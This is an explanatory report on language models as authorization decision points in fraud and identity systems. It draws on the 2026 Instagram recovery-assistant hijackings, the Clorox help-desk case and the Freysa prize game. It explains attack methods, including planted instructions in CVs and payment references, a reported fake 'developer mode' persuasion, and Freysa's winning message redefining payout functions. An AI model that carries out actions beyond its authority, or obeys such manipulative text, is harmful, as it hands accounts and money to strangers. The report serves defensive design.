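# Language models as authorization decision points in fraud and identity systems

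## How a language model comes to decide who gets access or money

A language model is a program that responds to text with text, using patterns it learned from very large amounts of writing. Banks, online platforms and contact centers first used these models to answer customers' questions. Some now connect them to account and payment systems, so that a model's output can reset a password, send a refund or unfreeze a card. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published for language models between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on other systems instead of only reading from them.

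Connecting a language model to an account system makes it part of authorization, the process of deciding who may do what. An authorization decision allows one requested action on one account, refuses it, or demands more proof. The requester is whoever asks for the action, honest or not.

### Three decisions before language models

Account recovery restores access for someone who has lost the normal means of logging in, usually through an account reset. For a long time, most websites followed a fixed rule of sending a link to the email address on file and letting whoever controlled that mailbox choose a new password. If the customer had lost the mailbox too, help desk staff asked scripted questions and judged the answers. A wrongful reset does more damage than most single errors because it gives the wrong person the means to pass every later check. When attackers hijacked Instagram accounts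 in 2026, the decision at stake was whether to grant a reset.

Payment release is the decision to let money leave an account. Simple rules checked the balance, the daily limit and the list of blocked recipients. Banks added statistical models that turned the amount, the device, the recipient's history and similar fields into a risk score. A rule then compared the score with a threshold and either released the payment or queued it for a fraud analyst. Very large payments often needed approval from two people. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Core Spec*, which defines a standard language for writing access rules, uses this requirement as an example of a policy with more than one approver.

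A step-up is a demand for stronger proof of identity, such as a one-time code or a call back to a known number, before a risky action goes ahead. Here too, a rule usually matched each range of risk scores to a demand. The demand has to be strong enough to stop thieves without locking out customers, who would otherwise call the help desk to recover their accounts.

Machine learning was already part of these decisions, but a scoring model only read a fixed list of fields and returned a number. A fraudster could try to look ordinary to the model but could argue only with the human staff, and careful institutions limited what a misled employee could do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker or make threats, so software with fixed rules caps the refunds. A language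 model in the same job can also be persuaded, and whether the same caps apply to it depends on how developers connect it to the refund system.

### Decision points, enforcement points and facts

The vocabulary for describing those connections predates language models. *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, first published in 2014 by the US standards institute NIST, describes attribute-based access control. Under this method, software grants or refuses an operation by applying rules to attributes of the requester, attributes of the thing requested, and conditions such as time, place and threat level.

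The decision point determines whether an action is authorized, and the enforcement point carries out or blocks the action accordingly. A third component, the policy information point, supplies the attributes that the decision point needs. For a bank transfer, the enforcement point is the code that can move the money. It pauses and queries the decision point, which fetches the customer's limit and the strength of the login from the bank's records, applies the rules and returns an answer. In XACML, the answer can be permit, deny, or one of two other values for cases where the rules fail to evaluate or do not apply. It can also include an obligation, an extra operation for the enforcement point to perform, which could be used to require step-up authentication.

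The decision depends a good deal on where the attributes come from. A verified fact is a value taken from a system the requester cannot write to. The phone number on file is normally a verified fact, unlike a requester's statement that the number has changed. But if a stranger replaced the number on file an hour ago, it is no longer verified, because it is only what the stranger claimed.

NIST also distinguishes natural-language policy from digital policy. Natural-language policy is written for people and may be ambiguous and hard to turn into code. Digital policy compiles directly into something a machine executes, and someone has to translate the natural-language policy into it. Deterministic policy consists of rules, written in code or a policy language, that always give the same answer for the same inputs. A policy engine is software outside the language model that evaluates those rules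 for each request. A developer who writes "only help verified customers" into a model's standing instructions has skipped the translation. The instruction is still natural-language policy, and the model interprets it anew in every conversation.

### One request in three arrangements

Suppose someone types "change my email and send a reset link" to a bank's assistant. If the assistant changes the email first, the link goes to the new address.

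The model can act on this only through a tool call, a structured request for another system to do something. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the sequence. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model returns the name of a tool with values filled in, such as an account number and a new address. The application's own code runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. Because this code always sits between the model and the account, it is an enforcement point, even if its developer didn't think of it as one. Systems differ in which component's decisions the code enforces.

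In the first arrangement, the model has no account tools and can only give information, such as where to find the settings page. The customer logs in there, and the account service applies its own rules, as it would for someone who had not used the chat. A requester who manipulates this model can get bad advice from it, or any private text the developer has given it access to, but cannot get a reset.

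In the second, the model proposes a tool call, and rules check the call before it runs. They might require that the session belongs to this account, that the customer has confirmed the change from the old address, and that no contact detail changed in the past week. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes this check as a function that takes the tool call, a record of the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules. The function returns allow, deny or escalate, along with a signed log entry. No model runs inside it, an expired or missing input produces a denial, and the tool cannot execute without an "allow". *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a theorem that if the checker is correct, sits outside the model and every call passes through it, then no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action run. The theorem nearly restates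 its own conditions, and the hard part is making the checker correct.

Suppose a tool permits an email change when its "identity verified" field is true. If the model fills in that field after chatting with the requester, the model has made the decision, even though the rule is deterministic. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) holds that no element of the policy may come from a model's output at any stage, including drafting.

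In the third arrangement, the model *decides*. It reads the request, judges the proof and calls the tool, which then runs. Any rules are in its instructions. Two research simulations of banks work this way. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with emotional users, the written policy tells the agent to authenticate people by looking up their client number from their email address, which is hardly secret. The agent can then freeze accounts, add and verify beneficiaries, and send those beneficiaries money. *FraudBench* (2026) requires the agent to check two of four identity fields and log the result, but whether an account takeover succeeds still depends on whether the agent does the check properly and waits until then to use the sensitive tools.

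### How the model becomes the decision point by default

Few institutions would choose the third arrangement if someone described it in those terms. It seems to arise mostly because it is the default when a developer connects a tool and adds nothing else.

The best evidence is Mellafe Zuvic's audit of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. The audit distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools the model can use, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a specific call with specific values may go ahead. All three toolkits gate capabilities, but by default none of them checks a call's values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. LangChain, for instance, ordinarily looks up the tool by the name the model has given, checks that the arguments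 are in the right format, and runs the tool, so a correctly formatted account number would pass even if it belonged to an attacker.

Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system and fed LangChain a fixed model output that would redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default path applied the change. A small rule checker with a list of the merchant's verified accounts blocked the same call. A companion test on LlamaIndex showed that the same check was missing there. The experiment was narrow and involved no live service, and developers can add the check themselves. Stripe's toolkit also relies on restricted keys that limit the kinds of operation a program may perform, and Stripe's remote servers may do more than its public code shows. Still, the finding concerns default behavior, which hurried teams tend to ship unchanged.

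The problem is worse when an agent uses one powerful account for every customer it serves, a common shortcut that OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists among the causes of what it calls excessive agency. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers to put authorization in the downstream systems and not to rely on a model to judge whether an action is allowed. Excessive agency ranks third on the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Downstream checks may not be enough, however. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) argues that the system behind the tool checks what the credential permits, but not whether this agent should make this call for this task. If the credential covers every customer's email address, the account system will let the agent change any of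 them.

tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents*, an engineer's blog post, describes the aftermath: the instructions forbade a certain lookup, the tool list allowed it, the model settled the matter somewhere in between, and nobody can produce a record of the decision "because no decision point existed". The diagnosis is slightly off. There was a decision point, and it was the model. What the institution lacked was a decision record, the stored inputs, rules, model version and outcome from which someone could reconstruct what happened.

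### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority induces it to use its own. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. A customer entered that file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

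Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using. Patching the rules for opening files did not help much, because new exceptions created security holes and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. The rule eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy favored using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so that customers can pass on only the rights they have.

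A bank's assistant has the same two sources of authority, the bank's credential and the customer's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines when such an agent acts as a confused deputy. If R is the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs, the agent is a confused deputy when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent performs the access anyway. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent can read the personnel database, though the employee cannot. Having the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own prevents this.

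Limiting an agent to the requester's permissions works well for a logged-in employee but poorly for account recovery. The true account holder has every right to change the email address, but the requester may not be the account holder. The limit correctly denies a stranger access, but it also denies access to a locked-out customer. A person or system still has to weigh evidence of identity, and this is where a model that can hold a conversation looks most attractive.

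### Persuasion, injected instructions and ordinary bugs

Language can be used to confuse a deputy of this kind in two ways. Persuasion of the decider means getting a wrongful approval through what the requester says to the model. This includes attempts to override the model's instructions as well as false stories, such as one about a lost phone. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that the model reads, so that the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. In banking, the instructions could be hidden in the reference text on an incoming payment. The customer in the chat may be honest, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise describes the attacker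 as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world prompt injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, more than crude commands. Injection and persuasion still need different remedies because they reach the model through different channels. To limit injection, a designer can keep strangers' text away from powerful tools. David C passes on a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is reading. Persuasion uses the channel that customers need, so a designer can't close it, but can make approval depend on verified facts that the requester's words don't alter.

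An ordinary software bug differs from both because programmers can find it in the code and fix it. They can prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, by using queries that keep commands and data apart. Prompt injection is a similar attack, but David C points out that a language model has no such separation to enforce, since it only predicts the next piece of text, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Rule checkers have ordinary bugs. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's checker accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never registers as above the ceiling in a comparison. Testing exposed the error, and a stricter range check fixed it permanently.

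An incident can involve more than one of these flaws. If a requester persuades a model to perform a reset and the reset tool enforces no rule of its own, the missing rule is an ordinary defect that can be fixed in the usual way, even if news coverage focuses on how easily the chatbot was fooled.

### Windley's argument

Phil Windley, who writes on digital identity, argues most firmly for keeping language models out of authorization decisions in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025). He treats authorization as a problem of authority rather than natural language. Software must evaluate authority deterministically and enforce it consistently, which language models do not do. A prompt expresses what the developer wants from the model but cannot guarantee what the model is permitted to do. In his view, the system should therefore finish authorization before it assembles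 the prompt, and give the model only what the decision has cleared. Of the three arrangements, his argument allows a model that talks. It also allows one that proposes, with a small extension from reading data to taking actions.

The appeal to determinism is probably the weaker half of the argument. Help-desk staff are not deterministic, and institutions have let them decide for decades. Making a model nearly repeatable would also help little, since a requester who fails with one story can try another. The more serious problem is that the requester writes part of the decision point's input, and the wording can change the decision. This problem is enough to support the conclusion, but it also applies to human staff.

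A harder problem is that Windley's example concerns access to documents, where someone has already recorded who may read what, whereas account recovery begins when the usual record is no longer useful. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes a rival approach, which builds authorization into the model itself by giving it explicit permission labels and training it to reason about them before it answers. The paper argues that the right decision depends on the knowledge a question implies as well as on the user's permissions, and that working out what a question implies is a language problem. The labels would still have to come from a source the requester cannot edit.

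If Windley is right, wrongful resets and payments should occur mostly where the model makes the decision, and better-worded instructions should do little to prevent them. Frauds that got past sound rules, or that a model caught after the rules had allowed them, would be evidence against the argument.

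## Account resets: Instagram in 2026 and the Clorox help desk

In the spring of 2026, strangers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking a chat assistant to start password resets for them. The hijackings look like the failure that Windley's argument predicts, but Meta, which owns Instagram, says the assistant did its job and an ordinary software check behind it failed. The two explanations call for different repairs. A lawsuit over an older attack, in which human help-desk staff allegedly gave passwords to a stranger over the phone, gives some idea of how much a language model adds to a weakness that help desks already had.

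### The assistant Meta launched

People locked out of Facebook and Instagram had long struggled to reach a person at Meta, and Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) describes the assistant as the company's response. Meta first announced it in December, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), as a test on Facebook. The announcement also said that Meta's systems had become better at recognizing the devices and places a person usually logs in from, and that locked-out users could now send a selfie video as further proof of identity. Meta reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen that year by more than 30% in relative terms.

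Meta launched the assistant widely on March 19, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). It could reset passwords and update profile settings, and it typically replied in under five seconds.

How much of this applied to Instagram is less clear than the later headlines suggest. Meta wrote that the assistant could take such actions on Facebook and would do so on Instagram "in the future", and its product page, *Customer support*, listed password resets as "coming soon to Instagram". But the launch announcement also described a second rollout for people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. The attackers presumably got in through this rollout. Meta later told state officials that the compromised system was an Instagram recovery tool named High Touch Support. Press coverage treats that tool and the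 assistant as the same thing, but the launch announcement does not use the tool's name.

### How a takeover worked

The fullest public account comes from a video that hackers posted on Telegram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker first used a VPN to make their traffic appear to come from near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset for the target's account, opened a chat with the support assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.

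*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that describes the last steps of the attack. The attacker copied the code into the chat, the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password, and the attacker chose a new one. None of these steps involved the real owner's mailbox. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch checked the attacker's mailbox, which was publicly readable, and found that the code had arrived. This corroborates the hackers' video, which could have been staged.

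Two of the signals in this sequence look like security checks but prove very little about who owned the Instagram account. Meta's systems used familiar locations, among other things, to tell owners from thieves, but a requester can choose their apparent location with a VPN. Sending a code to an email address and asking for it back is a sound way to learn whether someone controls that mailbox. But the attacker had just supplied the address, so returning the code proved only that the attacker controlled the mailbox.

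The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a claim by the security blog The CyberSec Guru that Meta sometimes asked for a selfie video and that attackers got past this check by generating one from the victim's public photos. No other report of the hijackings confirms this. If it is true, a stronger identity check also failed, for reasons unrelated to how the chat model handled the request.

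The attackers wanted publicity and money. They put pro-Iranian images on the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and reportedly on the dormant account of the Obama White House. Meta disputes that the White House account was among the victims, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). The attackers also took short usernames, which collectors buy on a gray market. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers valued these names at more than half a million dollars, while the Decoder gives a reported figure of over $1 million for two names alone.

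### What Meta reported and repaired

On Friday, June 5, Meta notified state attorneys general, as US states require after many data breaches. The entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach from April 17 and its discovery to May 31, so the abuse ran for about six weeks before Meta noticed. That averages about 450 accounts a day, though the daily number probably rose sharply at the end, once the video spread.

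The meaning of the total depends on how Meta counted. Meta's letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), reports 37 potentially affected users in that state. It defines them as people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls that figure an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) says that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people. If Meta used the same definition in both states, the total is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound on completed takeovers, and it leaves out people whose passwords the attackers reset without getting in. The Maine entry gives June 19 as the date for notifying users, so the figure counts people Meta believed were affected,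 most of whom had probably not yet received a formal notice when the press reported it.

An intruder could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and seen which other accounts the owner had linked. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what, if anything, intruders had looked at. According to the Maine entry, Meta offered no identity theft protection.

According to the letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled every reset link that the faulty path had produced. It placed the affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told their owners to set new passwords and log in again through verified channels. It promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would fix the check that compares the email address a requester gives with the one on the account. It also started a review of similar recovery processes on its other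 platforms.

Coverage up to mid-June 2026 mentions no lawsuit or regulatory penalty over the hijackings. An earlier case suggests that victims could struggle in court. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026), Judge William Orrick dismissed all claims by a proposed class of Facebook users whose accounts hackers had misused. The users had not identified any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. Orrick allowed them to file a more explicit complaint. The ruling came before the assistant's launch and did not concern a reset that Meta's own system had carried out for a stranger.

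### Two conflicts in the reports

The first conflict is over whether the attack defeated two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password. The Decoder reported that the attack bypassed it entirely. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the attackers complete the two-factor check. But Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video said their method failed on every account with two-factor authentication turned on, and Meta's letter likewise limits the successful logins to accounts without it.

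The hackers and Meta are probably right that the attack did not get past a second factor. The hackers had good reason to exaggerate but did not. The other reports may have confused the code sent to the new mailbox as part of the reset with the separate code required to log in to an account with two-factor authentication. Meta's figures alone can't confirm that no such account was taken over, because Meta counted only accounts without a second factor.

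The sources also disagree about how long people had known about the flaw. According to Tangermann, 404 Media reviewed Telegram messages indicating that people had known for several months. The Decoder, again relying on The CyberSec Guru, traces the first mention on Telegram to late March, within two weeks of the launch. Meta's earliest date is April 17. These dates are compatible if a few people discussed or tested the method before anyone used it in a way that Meta could later identify.

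The dates for the repair are harder to reconcile. The Decoder reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday, May 29, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, announced on Monday, June 1, that the company had fixed the issue. On Tuesday, TechCrunch found more users reporting hijacked accounts and members of a Telegram channel claiming that the method still worked. TechCrunch said it could not tell whether all of these accounts were hijacked with the same technique. Some owners may also have noticed only on Tuesday that their accounts had been hijacked over the weekend.

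### Was the assistant persuaded?

Most of the press wrote that hackers had tricked or talked the chatbot into giving up accounts. Experts who spoke to Reuters classified the attack as prompt injection, as did the Decoder. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that support bots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to persuade or trick. Schneier, a security writer, concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

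Meta gave a different account in its letter, writing that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended." Users could ask the tool to email them a reset link. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not check that the address given was the one on the account, so it sent links to addresses it should have rejected.

One way to test these readings is to imagine a model that always follows its instructions, whatever the requester says. Whether it would have prevented the losses depends on what those instructions were. If it was instructed to collect an email address and pass it to the reset service, on the assumption that the service would check it, it would have passed on the attacker's address and the attacker would have received the link. If it was instructed to help only the true owner but had no way to find out who that was, it would have had to refuse everyone,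 including the true owners. Only a model that could see the address on file, and was instructed to compare it with the new one, would have stopped the thieves while still helping owners who had kept their mailbox. One line of code can make that comparison more reliably than a model.

If the reset service had correctly compared addresses, it would have refused to send a link to the attacker's address, no matter how easily the model was fooled into requesting one. This loss could have happened without poor judgment by the model, and better judgment alone would not reliably have prevented it.

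The attackers' wording fits this reading. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attack, describes a polite request that named the account and the new address. The hacker did not invent a crisis, forge evidence or try to override the model's instructions in that request. According to TechCrunch, the hackers did falsely tell the assistant that they owned the accounts, and in a loose sense it believed them. But every honest user of a recovery tool also claims to own the account. "Prompt injection" fits even less well, since the attackers were using the tool for its advertised purpose.

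Meta's account of the mechanism is probably right, but its conclusion that the tool "worked properly" is much too generous. Meta's letter says that disabling the tool removed the faulty path from live use, which suggests that the path existed mainly to serve the tool and so was hardly separate from the product, even if it was separate from the language model. The letter also does not describe the model's instructions or the tool call it made, or explain how a request to *link* a new address, as shown in the video, became a request to send a reset link. Meta would need to release those details to show whether the designers had relied on the code to check ownership, or whether the chat and the code had each been built on the assumption that the other would check it.

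Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift gave Reuters a diagnosis that does not depend on the answer. He blamed the architecture, because Meta had given the model privileged actions without the access controls that should go with them. In this report's terms, the enforcement point carried out the reset without checking any rule about ownership, so the assistant's tool call became the authorization decision, whether or not anyone intended it. This supports Windley's conclusion that authorization belongs outside the model more than it supports the idea that the main danger is clever wording that manipulates the model.

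Schneier objects that Meta had probably blocked one tactic while many others remained, and that nobody can block them as a class. He is right about tactics that work on a model's judgment, but for this one action, a comparison with the address on file blocks the whole class because the requester's wording is not an input to the check. The Decoder reports a second method that would fit Schneier's warning better. Attackers using Facebook's recovery process reportedly convinced the assistant that it was in a special developer mode, then gave it supposed evidence that the account had been hacked. That report also comes from The CyberSec Guru. If it is accurate, the model's judgment mattered there, and a model that could not be persuaded would have helped.

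### The Clorox calls

The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity before adding a new email address. Human agents are supposed to do this, but the cleaning products maker Clorox alleges that the people on its help desk did not verify identity.

Clorox had outsourced its help desk to Cognizant, a large IT services company. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant in the Superior Court of California in Alameda County, alleging that Cognizant had given a criminal the credentials to Clorox's network over the phone without authenticating the caller (CRN, *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, 2025). According to a summary of the complaint by the aggregator Particle News, the hacking group Scattered Spider made the calls on August 11, 2023.

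Benzinga reproduces part of one alleged call, in which the caller says they have no password and can't connect. The agent offers to provide one and, when the caller asks what it is, begins to read it out. Clorox says it has audio recordings and that similar lapses happened several times that day. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three conversations, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Particle News adds that agents allegedly reset multi-factor authentication as well as passwords, which would have removed the safeguard that appears to have protected many Instagram users.

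Clorox's complaint states that "Cognizant was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques." Much of the Instagram coverage made the same point about Meta's assistant. In both cases, the attacker seems to have asked for a reset with little pretext and received it.

Clorox claims losses of about $380 million, including about $50 million for repairs, according to Particle News. The attack crippled its corporate network and disrupted its ability to fill orders. Clorox attributes some of the loss to the calls and some to Cognizant's response afterwards, which it says was slow and clumsy. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

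On March 25, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a state judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of Clorox's suit against Cognizant continue. No court has yet decided whether the calls happened as Clorox describes them.

Clorox says that it updated its procedures for resetting credentials in February 2023, six months before the calls, and that the help desk agents ignored them. If so, an employee who always followed the procedures would have stopped the attack. This differs slightly from the Instagram case, where, by Meta's account, the code was supposed to enforce the rule but did not. Clorox's rule was in a written procedure, and the agents' software apparently let them reset a password without entering any proof that they had followed it. A reset function that does not run until it receives a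 verified fact, such as confirmation that the employee answered a call to the number on file, would have worked in both places.

### Human and model deciders

These two cases suggest that the same mistake has different consequences depending on whether a person or a model makes it. They can't show which makes more mistakes. Both became public because they went wrong, and neither Meta nor Cognizant has published how many honest people it helped or how many impostors it refused.

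The clearest difference is the effort and risk an attempt involves. A person who wants to deceive a help desk has to make a phone call, speak convincingly in real time, and leave a recording of a voice. Stealing a valuable Instagram name used to be harder still. TechCrunch lists the thieves' methods as phishing, taking over the victim's phone number, and bribing insiders at phone companies. In 2026 an attacker needed a VPN, a spare mailbox and a few minutes of typing. A refusal is also little obstacle, because the attacker can start a new chat, and even a small chance of approval adds up over many tries.

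A help desk can also take only as many calls at once as it has agents, which annoys customers but slows attackers down. A chat assistant can serve thousands of people at once, and attackers can script their requests. Meta advertised replies in under five seconds as a benefit to customers, but fast replies also help attackers. No published account establishes whether the Instagram attackers automated their requests, but 20,225 probable takeovers in about six weeks would have required about 480 successful calls a day by phone.

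People tend to make errors inconsistently. One agent follows the procedure while another is tired, new or eager to finish the call, and an attacker may have to ring several times to reach the second. Software repeats its errors, so once somebody had found the gap at Instagram, it was apparently open on account after account that lacked a second factor, and a short video was enough to teach others how to use it. The missing comparison in the code probably accounts for most of the attack's reach, because it was the same in every conversation, while a language model's answers vary somewhat.

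A help desk can fail almost as uniformly as software. If several agents at Cognizant gave out credentials on the same day, the team may have shared a habit of skipping the check. Uniformity also makes software easier to fix. Meta could switch off its tool for everyone in a day, whereas a company that discovers a bad habit in its help desk has to retrain people and then check whether the training worked.

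A human agent may notice things that nobody wrote into a procedure, such as a fifth odd call in an afternoon. Software can also look for such patterns. In its launch announcement, Meta described an AI system that had prevented a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits that each looked harmless alone. The Instagram attackers used a VPN to avoid the location signal. Meta has not explained why the other signals did not trigger an alarm during the six weeks.

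Human error can also be expensive. Clorox says a handful of phone calls led to a loss of $380 million, because the passwords gave access to its internal network. Most of the Instagram accounts were worth far less to a thief. The harm from one wrongful reset depends mainly on what the account gives access to. Replacing people with a model changes how many wrongful resets an attacker can get, and how fast.

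### What NIST requires for account recovery

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), volume SP 800-63B-4, set out what proof an organization should demand before it restores access. NIST wrote them for US government systems, and they do not bind Meta, Clorox or Cognizant. They appeared in July 2025, almost two years after the Clorox calls, so they can serve only as a benchmark for that case.

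The guidelines recognize four general methods of recovery: a recovery code saved in advance, a code sent to a recovery address on the account, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. The organization must require more proof for accounts that support stronger logins. One code from any of the first three methods is enough for an account that never went through an identity check, which includes any account that a password alone can open. An account that supports two-factor login requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code and a login factor that the person still has, or a repeated identity check. For some accounts at the highest level, the organization must match the person's face, fingerprint or other biometric against a sample taken at an in-person enrollment.

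A code sent to a recovery address must have at least six random digits, and it expires after 10 minutes if sent by text message or 24 hours if sent by email. The organization must limit wrong guesses. It must also send a notice of every recovery to the addresses stored on the account, with instructions for anyone who did not request the recovery.

Someone who forgets a password but still has another way to log in must use it, and NIST treats the new password as an addition to the account rather than a recovery. This rule might have applied to a Clorox employee who had lost only a password and still had a working second factor.

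| NIST requirement | Instagram | Clorox help desk, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Proof through a saved code, a code sent to an address on the account, a trusted contact or a repeated identity check | Missed: the code went to an address that the requester supplied | Missed: agents asked for no proof |
| Stronger proof for accounts with two-factor login | Not tested: the reported takeovers involved accounts without it | Missed: agents reset the second factor too |
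| Confirmation of a new recovery address by the account holder | Missed: the code confirmed the mailbox but not the person | Does not apply |
| Notice of the recovery to addresses already on the account | Unclear | Not reported |
| A documented risk analysis for any other method, such as dealing with an agent | Not public | Not reported; Clorox says written procedures existed |

The third row shows how a system can perform a step from the standard without achieving its purpose. NIST tells organizations to send a confirmation code to a new recovery address before accepting it, and Instagram's assistant did roughly this. But the rule assumes that the person returning the code is the account holder, which someone in the middle of a recovery has not yet shown.

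Probably only some of the original owners received a notice, or the notice did not always help. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee whose account the attackers took, wrote on X that the password had changed without Wong's knowledge and that several reset requests had arrived. Wong told Reuters that reinstating the account took about 5 to 10 minutes. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

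The last row of the table matters most for language models. NIST allows organizations to add their own method, and its example is "interaction with a CSP agent". A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organization that manages people's means of logging in. The clause requires a risk analysis and documentation, but it does not specify whether the agent must be human or what proof the agent must see. Elsewhere, the guidelines require a code for accounts without an identity check, so under the stricter reading, an agent may guide the person through recovery but cannot waive the code.

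On that reading, recovery will sometimes be slow and sometimes impossible. NIST accepts that it will be less convenient than an ordinary login and may involve long waits. An Instagram user who never verified their identity with Meta, saved no recovery code, named no trusted contact and lost access to the only email account on file could not recover the account. People in roughly that position would benefit most from an assistant that can link a new email address, but in a chat they look the same as the attackers did.

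## Payment release: Freysa and the Grok wallet

The role of the model's judgment is easier to see in two cryptocurrency cases than in the Instagram hijackings, where a missing software check would have let the attackers in anyway. In a game called Freysa, the developers made a language model the only safeguard on a pot of money and invited the public to persuade it to pay out. In the other case, a stranger obtained three billion tokens from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok, although Grok could only post public replies.

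### A model with one rule

Freysa, a game that opened on November 22, 2024, let players pay in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, to send messages to a model that controlled a prize pool. The model could call one function to approve a transfer and another to reject it. Approval sent the whole pool to whoever had written the message and ended the game. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the model's instructions defined sending the money as failure "regardless of anything that is said". No other rule could block the payout once the model approved it.

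The developers published the instructions and the source code. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison (2024) counted this in the game's favor because he was skeptical of similar contests that hide the prompt. The first message cost $10, and the fee rose 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The prize pool received 70% of the fees. By the end, 195 players had sent 482 messages and the fee had reached about $444. The winner collected $47,316.

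Most players tried to persuade the model to break its rule against paying anyone. Some posed as security auditors, and one told the model that approving the transfer would build trust between humans and AI. The winning message was instead written to look like administrative text. It redefined the model's two functions, so that approval applied to incoming money and rejection to outgoing money, and then offered a donation. Under the new definitions, the model could accept the donation by calling the approval function and still follow its rule. The function's code had not changed, so the call paid out the pool.

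The model's only information about what its functions did was text, and the requester could add to that text. Stricter wording of the rule would not have removed this flaw, because the winner never disputed the rule. The remedy is to have code check what the call will do. Code that read the direction, amount and recipient from the transaction itself would have distinguished emptying the treasury from receiving a $100 gift. Freysa's rule was so simple that the developers could have enforced it by giving the model no way to pay, but the game required that a payment be possible.

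Players also won the next two rounds, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The second round was worth $12,920, and its winner used a similar method. The third is weaker evidence about payments because its stated goal was to get the model to say "I love you", and the winner broke no rule by getting it to do so.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

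Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if a model wrongly approves a payment in only one of every 200 attempts (*p* = 0.5%), the chance of at least one wrongful payment in 500 attempts (*n* = 500) is about 92%.

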